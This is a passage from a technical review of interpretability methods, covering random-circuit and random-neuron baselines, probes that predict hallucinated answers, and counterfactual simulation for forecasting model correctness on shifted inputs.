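If a circuit produces all of the model's behaviour on a task, a random circuit should match its faithfulness about as often as the random circuit contains it. Shi and colleagues plotted both probabilities against the size of the random circuits. The docstring and induction circuits performed similarly against random circuits, but random circuits were not equally likely to contain them. The researchers take this as a sign that the induction circuit comes closer to producing all of the behaviour.

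Redundancy makes random circuits more likely to succeed. Suppose the task has 20 steps, and any one of $r$ interchangeable edges can carry out each step. A random circuit then only needs to keep at least one edge per step, which has a probability of

$$\big(1-(1-p)^r\big)^{20}$$

| Interchangeable edges per step | Half the model kept | 90% of the model kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 82% |
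| 3 | 7% | 98% |
| 5 | 53% | over 99.9% |

Having alternatives for each step of a circuit helps far more than having a spare copy of the whole circuit. If the model had a second complete copy of the 20-edge circuit, and parts of the two copies couldn't be combined, the chance that a random circuit half the model's size works would only rise from one in a million to two in a million.

The calculation doesn't account for the possibility that a random circuit missing a few useful edges may still be partly faithful. It also leaves out that a circuit with every useful edge may score badly because it lacks the parts that normally counteract some harmful component.

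### Newer circuits in larger models

Later comparisons in language models also favour the selected circuits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studied whether a model predicts that the next word will name a person or a thing. For example, "engineer" is likely after "The bridge was inspected by the", but "storm" fits better after "The bridge was flooded by the". The researchers compared the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people with that of a similar number of nouns for things.

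They used EAP-IG to find circuits in four models, and for each model they took the smallest circuit they tested that reached a faithfulness of 0.85. Qwen's circuit needed only 1.74% of the model's edges, and the others needed 7% to 13%. The last column below is the difference between the two before it:

| Model | Circuit's faithfulness | Lead over random edges | Implied score of random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
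| GPT-2 small | 0.862 | 0.876 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.921 | 0.935 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.879 | 0.879 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.00 |

The random circuits recovered essentially nothing, as the containment calculation predicts, so the selected circuits' leads of 86 to 94 percentage points are almost the same as their scores. In all four models, the connection from the token encodings into the first MLP layer was among the most important. A random 1.74% of Qwen's edges would include that connection less than 2% of the time, and the chance of including everything the task needs would be lower still.

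Punzo and colleagues also ran a harder comparison. They removed the 20 highest-ranked edges from each full model, which reduced its faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06. Then they drew 100 sets of 20 edges from those ranked 21st to 200th. Removing even the most damaging set left faithfulness at about 0.75 in every model. The selection method therefore not only finds relevant edges but also ranks the most important ones above the rest.

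They then searched for a backup circuit in what remained after removing the top 20 edges, and found none with a faithfulness above 0.06. This adds little to the first result, since the model's faithfulness without those edges was already close to zero. But it suggests that these models have no close equivalent of GPT-2's backup name mover heads for this task, or at least none that EAP-IG can find.

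Each token-frequency circuit for copying words beat the random edge set in all 100 comparisons. By the binomial calculation, this supports the claim that such a circuit would beat at least 97% of random edge sets of its size.

### Random circuits with most of the model

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), which introduces CircuitKIT, uses much larger circuits in its comparisons. By default, the toolkit keeps 70% of a model's attention heads and MLP layers. A random circuit of that size contains, on average, 70% of the components in the selected circuit, so it is much more likely to reproduce the model's behaviour than a random 2% of edges.

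Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on IOI and Greater-Than in six models and divided each circuit's score by the average score of random circuits. The selected circuit scored higher in all 12 cases. On IOI, the ratio was 1.2 in Gemma-2-2B, 2.1 in GPT-2 small, 3.2 in Phi-2, 3.4 in Pythia-1.4B and 7.2 in Llama-3.2-1B. In the other seven cases, including all six for Greater-Than, the random circuits' average was zero or negative, so the ratio was undefined.

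Seth and colleagues are not always right to treat an undefined ratio as the strongest kind of separation. Suppose a circuit has a logit difference of 3. If the average for random circuits is 0.1, the ratio is 30, and if it is −0.1, the ratio is undefined, although the two cases are nearly the same. A circuit with a logit difference of only 0.2 would also get an undefined ratio if the random average were −0.1. Subtracting the random average from the circuit's logit difference, then dividing by the full model's, would give a measure that is easier to compare across tasks.

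Gemma-2-2B's IOI circuit scored only 20% more than random circuits did on average. It recovered all of the model's behaviour when the other components took their values from corrupted prompts, but only 24% when they were set to zero.

### A model in which random subsets do well

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions in a particle accelerator. The model has to tell top-quark jets apart from jets that come from lighter quarks or gluons. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random top-quark jet above a random jet of the other kind, is 0.979, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

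The main part of the model has 16 attention heads in four layers. Rai and Ganguly chose the six whose removal most reduced the model's confidence on top-quark jets, then set the other ten to zero and left everything else running. The resulting circuit had an AUC of 0.953.

For comparison, 200 random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, but their standard deviation was 0.125 and some scored below 0.65. Eight of them did at least as well as the chosen circuit. The circuit beat the other 192, so it would easily pass Shi and colleagues' test for beating 90% of random circuits, but it would fail the same test with a target of 95%.

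There are only 8,008 ways to choose six heads out of 16. If 4% of these subsets match the circuit's accuracy, as in the sample, about 320 do, and finding one would take about 25 random draws. Random search would be a practical way to find an equally accurate circuit in this model, but it would be hopeless in a language model with 32,000 edges.

The eight matches also show that the task doesn't need all six of the chosen heads, because only one of the 8,008 subsets contains them all. If three particular heads were enough, 3.6% of random subsets would include them, which is close to the observed 4%. Other arrangements could give the same figure, such as several interchangeable combinations of heads. Rai and Ganguly also conclude that the model is somewhat redundant.

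Part of the random subsets' performance may come from other parts of the model than the attention heads. A probe trained on the model's encoding of the particles, before any attention layer, had an AUC of 0.918. The feed-forward layers and the final classification layers also kept running in every test, so even a poor choice of heads left much of the classifier in place. The model's AUC with all 16 heads set to zero would be a better baseline than 0.5, just as faithfulness uses the empty circuit's score as its baseline.

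### What makes a fair baseline

The random circuits should be the same size as the selected one, but two circuits can have the same number of connections under one way of counting and different numbers under another. Punzo and colleagues' circuit for GPT-2 has 1,342 connections if each pair of components counts once, and 3,188 if connections to each of an attention head's inputs are counted separately.

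Matching size isn't enough if the random edges don't connect. An isolated circuit with no complete route from input to output can only give the same output as the fully ablated model, so its faithfulness is zero whatever else it contains. Suppose each of GPT-2 small's edges has a 1% chance of being in a random set. At each of the 12 layers, a route can skip the heads or enter one of 12 heads through any of three inputs, and it can use or skip the MLP layer. The expected number of complete routes is therefore

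$$0.01 \times \big[(1 + 36 \times 0.01)(1 + 0.01)\big]^{12} \approx 0.45$$

Fewer than half of such sets can contain even one complete route from input to output. A selected circuit of this size could beat most of them just by being connected, which some selection methods guarantee. Random walks avoid this problem because every path they produce is complete.

Random walks that choose equally among connections favour later components, though. If the input and 20 components in a row each connect to every later component and to the output, such a walk visits the last component half the time but the first only one time in 21. Circuits built from these walks have plenty of late edges but may lack early ones, even when they contain most of the model. If Shi and colleagues' walks chose this way, the edges missing from their 90% circuits would mostly be ones leaving early components. The model needs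 early heads to detect the repeated name in IOI, so those random circuits may have failed more often than circuits containing a uniformly random 90% of edges would.

A selected circuit could also beat random ones just because its components are in the right layers. To test this, a researcher can draw random circuits with the same number of components in each layer. The jet circuit has two heads in the first layer, three in the second, none in the third and one in the fourth. Only 96 subsets have that arrangement, so all of them could easily be tested. They would probably do better on average than the 200 random subsets did, since three of the four heads in the third layer had no significant effect when removed.

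The number of draws limits what a comparison can establish. If a circuit beats every random circuit, the smallest number of draws that supports a given claim at the 5% level is:

| Claimed share of random circuits beaten | Draws needed, with no losses |
|---|---|
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

Ten straight wins are too few to show that a circuit beats more than 80% of random circuits, because a circuit that beats exactly 80% would win ten times in a row about 11% of the time. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes its circuits as 80% more faithful than random circuits of up to 60% of the model's size. The 80% could be how much higher their faithfulness score is or the share of random circuits they beat. If it is the share, the claim needs at least 14 draws.

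How researchers summarise the random draws also matters, because a z-score can understate a circuit's advantage. CircuitKIT can compute this score, which is the circuit's lead over the random average divided by the standard deviation of the random scores. For the jet classifier, it is (0.953 − 0.869) / 0.125, or about 0.7. If the random scores followed a bell curve, the circuit would beat only 75% of random subsets, but it beat 96%. The z-score is low because a few very bad subsets widen the spread, while no subset can do much better than the full model. Rai and Ganguly report the percentile instead for a similar reason.

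Circuits can also be compared with baselines other than random selection. Seth and colleagues compare some circuits with the components that have the largest weights, which anyone can find without running the model on the task. Punzo and colleagues use an even stricter baseline of other highly ranked edges. If a selection method can't beat alternatives like these, its lead over random edges may only show that it avoids parts that do nothing.

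### Circuits that beat random ones and still fail

Seth and colleagues found a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Its score was 1.71 times that of random circuits and 1.44 times that of the components with the largest weights. The circuit recovered 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests when the researchers replaced activations in the rest of the model with corrupted ones. But when they set those activations to zero instead, the circuit favoured complying with harmful requests, the opposite of what the model does. Scoring higher than random circuits therefore did not guarantee that the circuit would reproduce the model's refusals.

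A circuit that outperforms random circuits also isn't necessarily the only good one. In Seth and colleagues' tests on IOI in GPT-2 small, Hsu and colleagues' method produced a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.89 with corrupted activations and 1.00 with zero ablation. Yet its 15 highest-ranked components included none of the 15 standard IOI heads that the researchers looked for. Twelve of those components were MLP layers, which the published circuit doesn't cover.

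A method's advantage over random circuits may not carry over to pruning either. Seth and colleagues removed 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and tested it on yes-or-no questions. The model kept 52% of its original accuracy when they chose the parts at random and 57% when they used EAP-IG's ranking, although EAP-IG's circuits had beaten random ones in all 12 earlier comparisons. Using the ranking did preserve the model's general ability to predict text, which random removal destroyed. With IBCircuit, which selects components by training a mask over them, the model kept 99% of its accuracy.

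In another experiment, the researchers retrained only 30% of a model's parameters. Choosing the parameters that a selection method ranked highest gave no better results than choosing them at random. Across 16 combinations of method and model, the average difference in accuracy was −0.001. Many different sets of parameters can learn a task, even if only a few can perform it in isolation.

The animacy circuits had some of the largest leads over random edges, but they were unreliable on shifted inputs. Punzo and colleagues tested them on passive sentences from another dataset, with the same nouns as possible continuations. GPT-2's circuit was right 95% of the time and Llama's 91%, but Qwen's fell to 33%, while the full Qwen model scored 84%. When the researchers also replaced the nouns with names, all four circuits did badly:

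| Model | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 86% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 84% | 47% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 94% | 52% |

The comparison with random edges could not have predicted these failures, because it used the same kind of prompt as the search for the circuit. Running random circuits on the new prompts would show whether the selected edges still do better than random ones there, even when the circuit no longer matches the model.

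## Can behaviour be predicted by reading selected or random neurons?

A small random circuit usually fails because it has to reproduce the network's behaviour without the other neurons, and one missing part can break it. Probing is easier because the whole network runs as usual, and the probe only has to pick up information from the neurons it reads. If many neurons carry that information, it may hardly matter which ones the researcher chooses.

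### Adding up weak signals

Suppose a probe has to separate questions that a model will answer correctly from questions it will get wrong. Each neuron's average activation differs between the two groups by only 0.1 standard deviations, and everything else in its activation is noise. Adding up $n$ neurons multiplies the difference by $n$. If the noise in each neuron is independent of the noise in the others, it partly cancels, so the standard deviation of the sum grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. The two groups are then $0.1\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations apart. For bell-shaped noise, the probe's AUC is

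$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One neuron gives an AUC of 0.53, barely better than a coin toss, but 100 neurons give 0.76 and 400 give 0.92. All the neurons in this example are equally weak, so any 400 of them do as well as any other 400.

Real neurons share some of their noise, and shared noise doesn't cancel. If every pair of neurons has a noise correlation of $\rho$, the separation becomes

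$$0.1\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

which can never exceed $0.1/\sqrt{\rho}$, however many neurons the probe reads.

| Neurons read | AUC, independent noise | AUC, correlation of 0.01 | AUC, correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 400 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Limit for very large numbers | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between the neurons' noise makes 400 neurons less useful than 100 independent ones. A real probe may do better, because some neurons become more active before a wrong answer and others less active. If the shared noise moves both kinds in the same direction, the probe can remove much of it by subtracting one kind's activity from the other's.

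The same arithmetic suggests that selection should help more when a probe reads few neurons. Suppose the ten best neurons each separate the groups by 0.3 standard deviations, while ordinary neurons separate them by 0.1. With independent noise and well-chosen weights, a probe on the ten best has an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.59 for ten ordinary neurons. Adding 390 ordinary neurons to the ten best raises the AUC to 0.94, compared with 0.92 for 400 ordinary neurons.

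### Diffused redundancy in image models

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) tested random subsets of neurons in image classifiers, mostly from the last layer before the output. For each new task, they trained one linear probe on the whole layer and others on random subsets of it, drawing five subsets of each size. The tasks were to recognise 10 or 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), 102 kinds of flower, and 37 breeds of cat and dog.

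Above a certain size, almost any random subset did nearly as well as the whole layer. This table shows roughly how many random neurons a probe needed to reach 90% of the whole layer's accuracy, calculated from the proportions that the researchers report:

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 115 | 192 | 192 | 77 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 102 | 256 | 256 | 51 |
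| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 205 | 1,024 | 1,638 | 205 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 102 | 410 | 1,024 | 102 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 205 | 819 | 819 | 205 |

The 90% threshold is fairly lenient, since a subset would pass with 72% accuracy if the whole layer had 80%. Flowers are the clearest exception, because ResNet50 needed four fifths of the layer's neurons to classify them. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more neurons. That can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet50 needed no more neurons for 37 breeds than for 10 kinds of object.

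Narrow layers are another exception. In a version of ResNet50 with only eight neurons in its last layer, a probe needed around 90% of them, or at least seven. Probes needed fewer neurons in networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images, and in those trained on a larger image collection. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had almost no effect, although it might be expected to spread information more widely.

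The researchers compared random subsets with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, to find out why random subsets work. In ResNet50, once a subset contained more than about 20% of the layer, its probe did about as well as a probe on the same number of top principal components. A random subset of that size therefore captures most of the useful variation in the layer. Probes on random weighted sums of all the neurons did worse than probes on the same number of individual neurons.

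A similar average can still hide important failures. Using fewer neurons reduced accuracy disproportionately on a few classes, so a random subset might match the whole layer on most images but do badly on one kind of flower.

### Forecasting false answers before the model gives them

Studies of hallucination, where a language model gives a fluent but false answer, come closer to predicting behaviour than the image probes, which predict what is in a picture. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) tried to predict whether a model's answer would be false by reading neurons at the last token of the prompt, before the model had produced any of the answer.

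They ranked neurons using 8,000 factual prompts for each of three models, half of which the model had answered correctly. A neuron's score is

$$R_j = \left|\,\overline{\delta}_j^{\,\text{false}} - \overline{\delta}_j^{\,\text{true}}\right| \cdot \lVert w_j \rVert$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the neuron's output minus the signal that enters its gate, which controls how strongly the neuron responds. The bars denote averages over prompts with false or true answers, and $\lVert w_j \rVert$ is the size of the weights through which the neuron writes to the residual stream. A neuron gets a high score if its average contribution differs greatly between true and false answers. The score doesn't account for how noisy the neuron is or whether it duplicates another neuron.

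The researchers first tested the ranking on held-out prompts from the same dataset, with probes that read thousands of neurons. These are the AUCs:

| Neurons read | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random, average of 50 draws | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Low-ranked but highly variable | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Lowest-ranked | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

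The ranking identifies neurons nearly useless to this probe, yet random neurons did slightly better than the highest-ranked ones. A large random sample contains some good neurons from every layer. The highest-ranked neurons come mostly from the later layers, and the researchers suspect many of them carry overlapping information.

They then tested much smaller sets, of 4 to 256 neurons, on two other collections of questions, TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge, and TruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions. For each set size, they compared the highest-ranked neurons with 250 random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer. They kept the same ranking but trained new probes on each collection.

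| Model | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Selected neurons ahead at every budget | Ahead up to 64 neurons |
| Qwen | Selected neurons ahead at every budget | Not ahead at any budget |
| Llama | Selected neurons ahead at every budget | Slightly ahead up to 128 neurons |

On TriviaQA, the advantage of selected neurons over random ones was largest for the smallest sets, as expected from the toy calculation. Just 16 selected neurons beat a linear probe on the whole residual stream at the last layer. The TruthfulQA results are noisier because it has only 817 questions, but they show that a ranking of neurons that is useful on one set of facts may be no better than random selection on another.

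"Ahead" here means better than the average random set. Shi and colleagues set a higher standard for circuits, which had to beat 90% of random sets. The linear probes may also have favoured the selected neurons, because they penalise large weights and the researchers did not rescale the activations first. A neuron with small activations needs a large weight, so it is at a disadvantage even if it is informative. The ranking tends to choose neurons with large contributions, which need smaller weights.

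### When the probe recognises the dataset

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for medical questions, using probes trained on single layers of four models. Probes on selected neurons did better than probes on random ones mainly below about 50 neurons, and the difference had disappeared by about 300. In every model, a probe on 500 random neurons did better than one on the whole layer, probably because a probe with more than 10,000 inputs fits more of the noise in its training data.

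However, the researchers pooled four datasets on which the models' error rates were very different. Meditron, one of the medical models, gave false answers to 74% of questions from one dataset and 5% from another. A probe could therefore do well by recognising the type of question, without detecting anything about whether a particular answer will be false. The last column below, calculated from the numbers of true and false answers in each dataset, is the AUC of a classifier that knows only which dataset a question came from:

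| Model | Best probe | 500 random neurons | Whole layer | Dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.719 |
| Meditron | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.770 |
| PMC-LLaMA | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.758 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.667 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, knowing which dataset a question comes from predicts behaviour almost as well as reading the neurons. Within two individual datasets of exam questions, Meditron's probes had AUCs of only 0.56 and 0.58, while Llama's reached 0.85 and 0.78. Llama's probes must therefore detect something more specific than the dataset. Random neurons may work in Meditron only because many of its neurons respond to the format of the question.

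The neurons also share much of their variation. In each model, a single direction accounted for 48% to 77% of the variation in the layer, and a probe using only this direction had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.79. Once a probe has captured that direction, most additional neurons add little information.

### Different neurons, similar information

If many neurons carry the same information, a selection method may choose different ones each time without making the probe less accurate. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* on Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 MLP neurons. They used questions from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ-Open (questions people typed into a search engine).

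They generated ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. They then trained a Lasso-style probe and selected the neurons with nonzero weights, which left ten for TriviaQA, eight for BioASQ and four for NQ-Open. TriviaQA shared four neurons with BioASQ and one with NQ-Open, while BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none.

The probes nevertheless transferred in all six directions without retraining. Each value below is an AUC:

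| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

The probe for NQ-Open did well on BioASQ, although the BioASQ search had selected none of the same neurons. Correlations between neurons help explain this. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe left out. When several neurons are nearly interchangeable, Lasso tends to keep one and discard the others, and small changes in the data can change which one it keeps. On resampled data from the same collection, the selected sets overlapped by only 0.45 to 0.69 on average.

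Gemma's activations contain a signal that helps to predict false answers on all three collections, and a handful of neurons is enough to read it. But many different handfuls could be used, so calling the neurons that one search returns "the hallucination neurons" would be misleading.

The AUCs also overstate how useful the transfer was in practice. AUC measures only whether false answers tend to get higher scores than true ones. A user needs a cut-off above which to distrust an answer, and the cut-off did not always transfer. The BioASQ probe labelled answers from the other two collections as true or false with a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. A researcher would need some labelled answers from the new collection to choose another cut-off.

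### Do random neurons transfer too?

The "random baseline" of 0.500 that Cavus and colleagues list for the transfer tests is the AUC of guessing. They used random neurons only when they changed activations, so their results can't show whether ten random neurons would have transferred as well as the selected ones.

The study that introduced hallucination neurons did make this comparison. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them unchanged on other questions, using either the selected neurons or the same number of random ones. They read the neurons while the model was producing its answer, which is easier than predicting from the prompt alone. The table shows accuracy with selected neurons, then with random ones:

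| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78% / 62% | 76% / 59% | 91% / 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% / 56% | 66% / 53% | 43% / 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% / 68% | 74% / 67% | 97% / 70% |

Across six models and four collections, selected neurons did better than random ones in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on questions about things that don't exist, where random neurons were close to guessing and selected ones were worse. The sets were small, with about 160 neurons in Mistral and nine in Llama 3.1 8B, and selection should help most with small sets. The comparison does not show whether a few hundred random neurons would match selected ones on new collections, as they do on familiar ones.

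The question collections in these studies are also fairly similar, since most ask for short facts. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, used much more varied tasks. They trained probes on general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and finding security flaws in code, then tested each probe on all six. Averaged over five models, the AUC was 0.783 on a probe's own task and only 0.563 on the others. Probes for general knowledge scored between 0.51 and 0.63 on the other tasks. Transfer was best between law and science, at about 0.7 in both directions.

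Some probes did much worse than chance. In one model, the probe for code had an AUC of 0.21 on moral judgements, so it usually gave higher scores to correct answers than to false ones. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons signal errors in one domain and correct answers in another. A simpler explanation is that the probe detects which answer the model is about to give. If most errors on one task are a wrong "yes" and most errors on another are a wrong "no", a probe that detects "yes" would predict errors on the first task and correct answers on the second. Some test sets had as few as 26 examples, so the most extreme values may be partly due to chance.

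The two studies of transfer between collections are therefore compatible. A probe for wrong answers to trivia questions can be useful on other factual questions, but it predicts errors in law or programming poorly. Vaddi and Vaddi didn't test whether random neurons transfer better or worse.

### Predictive neurons may not control the behaviour

When Vaddi and Vaddi set their selected neurons to zero, the rate of false answers changed by only about 0.2 percentage points. Vankadaru and colleagues tried to steer medical models away from false answers and found no reliable difference between changing selected neurons and changing random ones.

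Cavus and colleagues found a small but statistically significant effect. On TriviaQA, setting the selected neurons to zero lowered the share of correct answers from 49.6% to 47.2%, while doing the same to random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Gao and colleagues found clearer effects on a different behaviour. Amplifying the neurons they selected generally made models more likely to accept false premises and to agree with users who wrongly corrected them.

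### Random choice as a fair sample

Random neurons can also serve as a sample of what a network contains. Researchers tend to publish explanations of the components they managed to explain, and these explanations are weak evidence about the components they didn't choose.

Curve detectors are neurons in an image classifier that respond to curved edges. Researchers switched these neurons off, which reduced the classifier's accuracy by 3.3%, and then replaced them with a hand-written algorithm that recovered about half of the loss. An online post, *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, describes this as the right kind of test because it checks whether people understand a component well enough to build a substitute. But curve detectors may be among the easiest circuits to understand, and according to the post, replacing even one randomly chosen neuron could be much harder.

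The post offers this as an opinion and gives no data on random neurons. Its author, who claims no expertise in interpretability, would not start with a random neuron either, and suggests finishing the work on curve detectors first. The author also worries that as models grow, their most understandable parts become easier to explain and their least understandable parts harder. If so, well-chosen examples would become increasingly misleading about the whole model.

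The scores for descriptions of single neurons support part of this argument. Only about one in 300 of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons scored at least 0.8. At that rate, a random sample of 100 neurons would contain none 72% of the time, although a researcher free to choose could fill a paper with good examples. In *Sparse Transformer*, descriptions of randomly chosen neurons from ordinary models also did only modestly better than guessing. These scores depend on how well a language model writes and applies a short phrase, so a low score doesn't prove that the neuron can't be explained.

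A small random sample can be informative. If researchers try to explain 100 randomly chosen neurons and succeed with none, they can say with 95% confidence that their method works on fewer than 3% of the network's neurons. If they succeed with 30, the true share is probably between about 20% and 40%. But a simple random sample gives a neuron that barely affects the output the same weight as one that affects it greatly. For predicting behaviour, it may be better to give neurons with larger effects a higher chance of selection.

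The choice of behaviour can introduce the same bias as the choice of neuron. The IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement tasks all have short prompts, fixed templates and answers that are easy to score. Researchers could instead pick random words from ordinary text and try to explain why the model predicted each one, to estimate how much of the model's ordinary behaviour an interpretability method can explain.

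## Can knowing the mechanism forecast success on unfamiliar inputs?

Probes that read hallucination neurons predicted false answers fairly well on similar questions but poorly on very different tasks. These probes can use any activation that correlates with errors, even one that has no effect on the answer. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether forecasts generalise better to unfamiliar inputs when they rely on the parts of a model that cause its correct answers.

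Each predictor estimates whether a model's unchecked answer to a prompt is right. The researchers built the predictors with familiar prompts only, then tested them on shifted ones. Most experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### Finding the variable that matters

The researchers start with an account from earlier studies of how the model solves the task. In the account for IOI, the model works out whether the name that occurs only once came first or second, then outputs the name in that position. This position is a causal variable, an intermediate result that determines the answer.

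Instead of a circuit, the researchers looked for a subspace, which is a set of directions in the residual stream at a particular layer and token. They found it with distributed alignment search (DAS), which swaps part of one prompt's activations into another. Suppose the base prompt mentions Mary and John and repeats John, so the answer is the first name, Mary. The source prompt mentions Tom and Anna and repeats Tom, so the answer is the second name, Anna. DAS replaces only the part of the base activations that lies in the subspace:

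$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\,r_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\,r_{\text{source}}$$

The rows of $Q$ are the directions that make up the subspace. If these directions encode only the position, the model should answer "John" after the swap. John is the second name in the base prompt and is not the right answer to either original prompt. Training adjusts $Q$ so that as many swaps as possible have the expected effect. The researchers trained on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly. For IOI, they chose 256 directions in layers 9 to 12, at the second occurrence of the repeated name.

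### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

One of the shifts replaced common American names with the names of ancient Chinese poets, written in Chinese, and the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. Suppose a prompt mentions Li Bai and Du Fu and repeats Du Fu. Counterfactual simulation then has three steps:

1. Run the model on this prompt and store its activations in the position subspace.
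2. Insert them into several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Measure how strongly the model now favours the first name in each of those prompts.

If the model computed the position properly, the inserted activations should work in almost any familiar prompt. If they work in only a few, the model probably reached its answer some other way, and the method gives that answer a low score. This method uses a human-readable account differently from applying the recipe by hand, which wrongly predicted failure on prompts that repeat both names.

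The score depends on whether the expected position comes from the prompt or from the model's answer, and the paper allows either. Suppose the model mistakenly computes "second" and answers "Du Fu". The inserted activations would then favour the second name everywhere, matching the model's answer, so the wrong answer would get a high score. Taking the position from the prompt would reveal the mistake, but anyone who knows the right position can check the answer without the score. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), which applies the same methods to a model's verdicts on computer programs, makes a related distinction between whether a subspace controls the verdict and whether the verdict is right.

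Value probing takes less compute because it only reads the subspace. The researchers train a linear classifier on familiar prompts to tell "first" from "second", then use the probability of the likelier value as the score. A probability of 97% suggests that the model has computed a clear position, while 55% suggests that it has not and may answer wrongly. Value probing can miss cases where the model computes a clear but wrong value, as can simulation based on the model's own answer.

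### Five tasks and ten shifts

| Task | Shift | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Chinese names | 98% → 83% |
| IOI | Reworded as a story and a question | 98% → 71% |
| PriceTag: is a price between two limits? | Different currency symbol | 96% → 91% |
| PriceTag | Typos | 96% → 80% |
| RAVEL: which country is a city in? | Template in Japanese | 90% → 86% |
| RAVEL | Example cities all from one country | 90% → 78% |
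| MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions | Options labelled Alfa to Delta | 65% → 60% |
| MMLU | Extra option claiming that A is correct | 65% → 55% |
| UnlearnHP: refuse to discuss Harry Potter | Longer passages | 97% → 96% |
| UnlearnHP | Reworded request | 97% → 92% |

A poster by Huang and colleagues gives an example of the new option labels, using an algebra question about the degree of a field extension. The right answer is 4. The model chose 4 when the options were labelled A to D, but 6 when they were labelled Alpha to Delta.

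The researchers compared their methods with two kinds of baseline. Confidence scores use the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in its answer. Correctness probes are trained on activations from right and wrong answers. Here, their inputs were activations either from the last token of the prompt or from "background" parts of the model with no causal role in the proposed mechanism. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

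These are the AUCs for seven of the ten shifts. The confidence column shows the best of four versions for each shift, and the probe column the better of the two locations, which favours both baselines:

| Shift | Confidence | Non-causal probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| PriceTag, currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
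| RAVEL, Japanese template | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL, one country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| MMLU, extra option | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts. Huang and colleagues report that it improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing averaged only 0.75 over the ten shifts, compared with 0.72 for the simplest confidence score, which needs no knowledge of the mechanism.

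### Where the advantage is small

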